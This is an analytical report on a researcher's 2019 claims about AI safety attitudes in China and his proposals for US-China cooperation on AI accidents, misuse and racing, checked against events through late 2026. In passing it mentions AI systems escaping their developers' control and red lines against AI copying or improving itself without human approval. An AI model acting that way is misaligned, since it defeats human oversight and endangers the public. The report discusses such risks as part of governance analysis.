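Political constraints make public statements harder to interpret. Logogram notes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, that some repeat a message because they are told to, and that others may talk about AI safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted technologists. But it rejects the idea that the statements are propaganda for foreigners, because most of those it collected were in Chinese and many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. When the party has not settled its view on an issue, experts' statements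 are some evidence of what they think.

The harshest criticism came in the spring of 2023 in *AI Safety in China*, whose writer had already published *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. *AI Safety in China* dismissed a new set of official AI guidelines as public relations and argued that domestic regulation reveals nothing about a government's willingness to sign a treaty. It also argued that Chinese scientists know which phrases help to get a paper published in the West, so a paper from Peking University may mention risk even if nobody there takes it seriously. The only significant safety group the writer could find was Tse's Concordia AI, called Anyuan in Chinese, which worked only on recruiting and supporting others. The writer could see "no field" after more than five years of such efforts.

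The same writer guessed in *AI Safety in China* that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in the country, most of them expatriates, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. This is a strong objection to inferring from Tse's quotations that China had a field of AI safety, but a weaker one to Tse's own claims, which were about opinions. The writer supports those claims, reporting that AI safety seemed less weird in China than in the West and that colleagues found the problem interesting and would consider working on it if a company paid well.

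Readers disputed much of this. One complained that *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* contained almost no evidence, not even a link to a Chinese newspaper. Under the later post, another attributed nearly all of the inactivity to the language barrier, and a third pointed out that prominent Chinese figures had just signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The critic also argued that none of the people who were optimistic about Beijing's guidelines understood China well. Part of this complaint has independent support. In 2022, Jordan Schneider, who runs the podcast and newsletter *ChinaTalk*, and Pradyumna Prasad estimated that only about 700 people in the United States studied China for a living outside the government, and that very few of them focused on catastrophic risk. They thought some of their numbers could be off by a factor of two.

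In 2019, most of Tse's listeners could not have checked his selection of Chinese views, and had little choice but to trust him. They had no sound basis for concluding either that Zeng Yi spoke for others in China or that he spoke only for himself.

### The record after 2019

Several of the people Tse quoted became more important. Zhou Bowen now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Logogram ranks among the most active organisations in China on AI safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi signed the 2023 statement on extinction and told the UN Security Council that AI would pose a risk of human extinction "in the short-term and the long-term". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Its list is longer than Tse's slides but is the same kind of evidence.

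The China AI Safety and Development Association is a better test because it is an institution. It debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, and its backers describe it as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues traced its origins through dozens of interviews and found that a small group with good connections abroad and in government had worked towards it for years. They name four notable figures in the group: Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, both of whom Tse had cited in 2019; Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council. Fu announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article.

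As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for the association, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time employees. The association appeared to exist mainly to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. It had not taken on testing Chinese models, although some of its members already did this. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mostly to take part in international discussions, and that economic growth through AI remained the leadership's immediate priority.

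The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect the priorities of the two audiences. A document from the launch has similar discrepancies. Its English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes early warning without mentioning thresholds. The English also switches between "safety" and "security" where the Chinese uses *anquan* throughout.

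Party leaders have also shown signs of concern. In July 2024 they called for a system to supervise AI safety, although the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, not loss of control. After the Politburo studied AI in April 2025, the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that regulation may follow, but still describe the association's outlook as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

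Tse has continued to make the optimistic case. The introduction to Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which featured Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, describes AI safety and governance in China as much more advanced than people generally appreciate. In the 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said Concordia had counted about 31 groups in China that had published a few papers on AI safety. He also described compulsory testing of public chatbots before release, with a national standard that covers 31 risks.

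The count of 31 groups and the estimate of 10 to 20 jobs could both be right, because a laboratory can publish a few papers on safety without employing anyone to work on it full time, and the two counts are more than two years apart. But with 31 groups, "almost nonexistent" would be a poor description of the research by 2025. Tse also has a stake in the subject, since Concordia exists to promote AI safety in China and advises both the government and the laboratories.

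Tse's evidence is more persuasive where it doesn't support his earlier case. In January 2019 he presented AGI as an emerging subject of Chinese public discussion. In 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese companies and policymakers talked much less than Americans about when AGI would arrive, and more about self-sufficiency, useful products and profit. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025, for using AI throughout the economy, did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Of the three claims in the slides, the one about AGI has therefore held up worst as a description of policy, though it still fits the views of scientists such as Huang, who was predicting in 2024 that AI would be able to do anything people can within 20 years.

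### "Nowhere near the U.S."

A listener at EA Global asked whether the West had an edge in developing AI. Tse answered that it was "quite clear" that China was nowhere near the United States in overall capability. He said Chinese companies concentrated on products and near-term profit. Tong Zhang, the director of Tencent's AI laboratory, was interested in ideas relevant to AGI but had left after two years to return to academia. People suspected that the company gave him little reason to do long-term research. In January, Tse had used this laboratory as his main example of Chinese interest in AGI.

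Tse also said that a typical team at Google Brain or Facebook's FAIR laboratory had two research scientists for each research engineer, while Chinese companies had the reverse ratio. When the moderator suggested that the Chinese government was better at long-term planning, Tse replied that it excelled at engineering projects such as railways and bridges, but not at Nobel-winning science.

The judgement was reasonable in 2019, but the gap did not last. Singer and colleagues date China's global competitiveness to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. Most current comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's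 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure may somewhat understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Even by the largest of these estimates, though, China is less than a year behind the best public models, so it would be wrong to describe it as nowhere near them.

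Tse may have been right about the product focus but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. He assumed that leadership in AI would depend on scientific breakthroughs, but much of the progress since 2019 has come from training larger models on more data, which takes a lot of engineering. A team with two engineers for every scientist may be well suited to that work, and to catching up with methods others have published. DeepSeek was also a new company, not one of the established firms whose incentives he had described.

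The narrowing gap makes it easier to judge whether China's concern was sincere. A country that is far behind has an interest in asking its rival for restraint and shared technology, so Xi's and Liu's appeals were weak evidence of concern when they made them. The safety association appeared within weeks of DeepSeek's success, and the Politburo's warning came two months later. China still had self-interested reasons to want cooperation, including American controls on the export of advanced chips, but by then its companies had more to lose from restraint.

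## His 2019 proposals for cooperation on AI safety

Tse had told his audiences that influential people in China shared the worry about advanced AI, so China and the United States might be able to act on it together. He began his 2019 talk at EA Global with examples of successful cooperation: no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for seven decades, smallpox was gone and the ozone layer was recovering. He did not expect the two countries to stop competing, but argued that they could still work together against AI accidents, misuse and racing, in which developers or states cut back on safety to get ahead. He called this "cooperative rivalry", a term he borrowed from the political scientist Joseph Nye.

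The transcript of the 2019 talk has no comments on the movement's forum, whereas readers had argued over the figures in the 2018 talk. People could also watch the 2019 talk on YouTube, so the lack of comments is only weak evidence that nobody engaged with it.

### Accidents

Tse cited the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as his example of an accident with effects across borders. American shares suddenly lost about $1 trillion, partly because of high-frequency trading algorithms, and the shock immediately spread to markets abroad.

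He found an encouraging precedent in the Partnership on AI, an alliance that American technology companies had founded to discuss good practice. The Chinese search company Baidu joined in 2018 and gave the safety and reliability of AI as a major reason. In his January slides, Tse quoted a statement that Baidu's admission was the beginning of the Partnership's "entrance into China". *Wired* reported in June 2020 that Baidu had left, citing the cost of membership. If the fee was the real reason, Baidu can't have valued the forum highly, but worsening relations between the United States and China may have mattered more.

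His other precedent was the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing. Tse called it by far the most extensive nuclear programme to receive direct funding from both governments, and said it focused on exchanging technical information and reducing the risk of accidents. But nuclear security mostly means protecting material from thieves and saboteurs, while preventing accidents is called nuclear safety. The centre is therefore a better precedent for cooperation against misuse, where rivals can teach each other how to guard a dangerous technology without sharing its designs.

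Tse suggested that Chinese and foreign researchers meet at the safety workshops of the big machine learning conferences. He wanted laboratories to measure safety with the same tests, building on DeepMind's work with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. He also hoped that ISO, the international standards body, would keep writing technical standards for reliability, and that the Partnership on AI's working group on safety-critical AI would discuss best practice.

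The work on standards has held up best. China takes part in ISO's committee on AI, which published an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks in 2021. Tests for reinforcement learning agents became less important when the leading laboratories turned to language models, but governments have taken up the idea of common tests. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported in November 2026 that the two countries would share testing methods through a new dialogue.

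### Misuse

Earlier in 2019, OpenAI had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to impersonate others, write misleading news or trick victims into revealing personal information. Tse took this as a reason for global coordination, since people anywhere could obtain the technology and use it in another country.

He pointed to FIRST, an international forum in which computer security teams share information about attacks. It grew out of the response to a 1989 computer worm and had, by Tse's count, ten American and eight Chinese members. FIRST is a good precedent because its members had a selfish reason to share information, since an attack on one could soon reach the rest. But politics still affected the forum, which suspended the Chinese company Huawei in September 2019 because of American export controls.

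Research on adversarial images also encouraged Tse. These images contain small changes that cause a machine learning system to misclassify them, for example by mistaking a toy turtle for a gun. A team from Tsinghua University won both the "attack" and "defense" tracks of a Google Brain competition on the problem, which suggests that Chinese researchers had something to contribute. The result also illustrates a difficulty Tse did not discuss, that research on defences often involves finding better attacks.

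Tse proposed common norms for publication. After the dispute over GPT-2, the Partnership on AI had held a seminar on whether researchers should publish less. The participants did not settle that question, but agreed that if the field moved towards restriction, it should standardise its rules for reviewing research before release. Tse thought laboratories in China and abroad could start with those rules.

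No such common rules followed. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but later kept its most capable models closed. Many Chinese companies instead released open-weight models. Tse's argument is stronger now that these models are only months behind American ones, because an American company gains little time by withholding a model. But an agreement would now be harder to reach, since many Chinese companies win users abroad by releasing their models openly.

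### Racing and common knowledge

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Tse, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking system because its sensitivity might make them look bad beside their competitors. The preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board confirms that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, but it gives the reason as reducing erratic driving and does not mention competitors. Both explanations could be true, but the crash is better evidence that engineers traded safety for a smoother ride than that competition made them do so.

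For cooperation among states, Tse looked to "no first use" pledges. When China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, it promised never to be the first to use one. Tse said that states had applied similar norms to blinding lasers and to offensive weapons in space. He acknowledged that it was unclear how to specify which uses of AI a pledge would forbid, or how to verify that a state had kept it. A no-first-use pledge also lets a state build as many weapons as it likes, so a promise about use may come too late if the danger is an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

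Tse thought that cooperation depended on common knowledge of the danger. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He mentioned game theory but left out the details, and the two-player example below is this report's own. Laboratories A and B each decide whether to be careful or to race. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

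| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose A believes there is a probability *p* that B will be careful. If A is careful, it can expect 4*p*. If it races, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Being careful is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be more than two-thirds. If *p* is 60%, A expects 2.4 from being careful and 2.6 from racing. It will race, even though it knows that both laboratories would be better off if both were careful.

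Both laboratories may understand the danger and still race, if each suspects that the other doesn't understand it. Private reassurance may not solve this, because laboratory A may learn that laboratory B understands but still worry that B doubts A and will therefore race. A joint public statement can remove several layers of doubt at once, which is a good argument for the declarations and meetings that Tse favoured. The laboratories could still race after such a statement, because if each expects the other to race anyway, racing remains the better choice, with a payoff of 2 instead of 0.

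If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing gives 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* whatever the probability. Each laboratory then races even if it is certain that the other will be careful, and both end up with 2. Common knowledge of these payoffs does not prevent this. The payoffs themselves have to change, for example through inspections that catch a racer or convincing evidence that a hastily built system would harm its owner too.

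Tse told the moderator that parties are more likely to cooperate if they share both tremendous gains and the dangers. The example suggests that this depends on the payoff for racing alone. An uncontrollable system would be a disaster for the winner too, and a government that believes this has reason to put that payoff at 3 or lower. A government that expects to control whatever it builds may put it at 5, in which case dialogue will not make being careful worthwhile.

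To make the danger easier to recognise, Tse proposed calling it "the Bostrom Trap", after Nick Bostrom. His model was Graham Allison's Thucydides' Trap, which leaders in both capitals had noticed. In 2013 Xi Jinping told a group of Western visitors that countries should cooperate to escape it. Tse's term seems not to have caught on. A well-known trap can also make things worse, since a government that learns from Allison that rivals usually fight may expect less restraint from the other side. In the example, A races if its confidence falls from just 70% to 60%.

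Tse also wanted laboratories in different countries to work together on topics from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at several American institutions. The paper was a precedent for cooperation between competing laboratories, but not between countries.

### OpenAI's promise

Tse said his most ambitious proposal was for other leading laboratories to adopt the policies in the OpenAI Charter. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

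In principle, such a promise could change the incentives, because a laboratory that expects help from its closest rival has less reason to hurry, and the rival no longer gains by overtaking it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. It could easily conclude that a Chinese laboratory did not share its values, and export controls might prevent it from helping one in any case.

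The clause was still in the published charter in 2025, but it had no visible effect on competition. In March of that year Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and OpenAI went on competing with it. OpenAI may have thought that Anthropic did not meet the conditions, but the conditions are so vague that competitors cannot rely much on the promise. No other leading laboratory is known to have made the same commitment.

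### Why laboratories and not the United Nations

Most of these proposals were for companies and researchers. Tse had explained this preference in 2018, when the moderator asked about the role of international organisations. He said he was "a little bit skeptical" about the UN because AI was developing so quickly that firms and civil society could respond sooner than a large bureaucracy. He also thought private firms would play a significant part in AI, whereas states had driven the development of nuclear and biological weapons. He wanted to explore agreements between firms or between laboratories, and what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of experts in several countries who share knowledge and standards and can influence policy.

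He also worried that world government might increase the risk of a permanent global totalitarian state. But he saw benefits in global governance for technologies such as synthetic biology, and said he was unsure how to weigh them against that risk.

In his January slides, Tse turned this preference into four routes to coordination: joint technical research on safety, alliances such as the Partnership on AI, an epistemic community of machine learning researchers, and bridges between the ethical principles that different institutions had published. He listed several Chinese principles as signs of common ground. Tencent's, for example, included a precaution that any AGI or superintelligence should serve the interests of humanity.

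For joint research, he listed seven existing partnerships, including MIT's with the Chinese companies SenseTime and iFlytek and the University of California, Berkeley's with Huawei. He described them all only as research, so they were evidence that the institutions could work together, but not that they were working on safety. Berkeley stopped accepting new research funding from Huawei in the same month as Tse's talk. In October 2019, the US government put SenseTime and iFlytek on a trade blacklist for their alleged role in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and MIT ended its work with iFlytek in early 2020.

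The epistemic community has done better. In his slides, Tse suggested a "Track II dialogue in AGI safety", meaning unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their agreement could not bind any company or government, but it was far more specific than the general principles Tse had collected in 2019.

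### Espionage, the military and the Party

Near the end of his EA Global talk, Tse acknowledged that he had left out industrial espionage, civil liberties and civil-military fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology and expertise between civilian industry and the armed forces. He thought each deserved its own balanced discussion. Leaving them out was reasonable for a short talk, but they were the main reasons a Western government might forbid what he was proposing, and they caused the trouble over his research partnerships.

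The 2018 Chinese white paper that Tse quoted in his slides recommended overseas research centres and technical exchanges as a way to solve hidden safety risks. The same passage said China should also use them to track the latest research and promote the development of AI "from narrow intelligence to general intelligence". An American official could read this as a plan to acquire technology, and the passage does not separate the safety work from these other aims.

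Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, address the question Tse had put aside of whether a given kind of joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that work on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. By these criteria, Tse's technical standards and publication norms look safer than the joint research on adversarial attacks that he admired. Verification, which he mentioned only as an open question, looks like one of the most promising subjects.

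An audience member, assuming that the Communist Party had the final say on everything in China, asked whether any progress was possible without it. Tse objected to the assumption that government involvement was bad. He said that if Tsinghua University organised a conference on AI safety with the government's approval, researchers could still collaborate there. This is a fair answer about conferences, but he did not say whether the Party has the final say, or what would happen if it wanted a Chinese laboratory to hurry when the laboratory wanted to slow down.

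Tse gave a better answer when the moderator mentioned the first gene-edited babies, born in China in 2018. Hundreds of Chinese scientists had condemned the experiment in an open letter, much as American and British scientists did, and the government then set out to improve its regulations. So Chinese scientists can influence policy, at least when it doesn't conflict with an important state interest. But in the same answer he compared AI to electricity, because it affects the whole economy as well as international security. A government has much more to lose by restricting AI than by restricting embryo editing.

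Tse was realistic about the political climate, calling the talk "forward-looking and aspirational" and saying it looked 5 to 20 years ahead. He worried most that Chinese scientists might be unable to get American visas, which would cut off the contact between researchers that most of his proposals relied on. In May 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to civil-military fusion.

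### The agreement of September 2026

The two governments eventually went further than the laboratories. In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel has much the same purpose as FIRST, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

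Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries had already held a first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade talks. Officials had also met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November". According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, the two sides would try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also discuss which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if one side failed to report.

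It is unclear whether that exchange took place on time. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xiong (2026) writes that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would address racing more directly than an incident channel, which is useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

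The Shenzhen meeting produced something close to a no-first-use pledge. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in any major military operation. This extended a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has an obvious way to check that the other is complying, which is the weakness Tse identified in 2019.

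Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.
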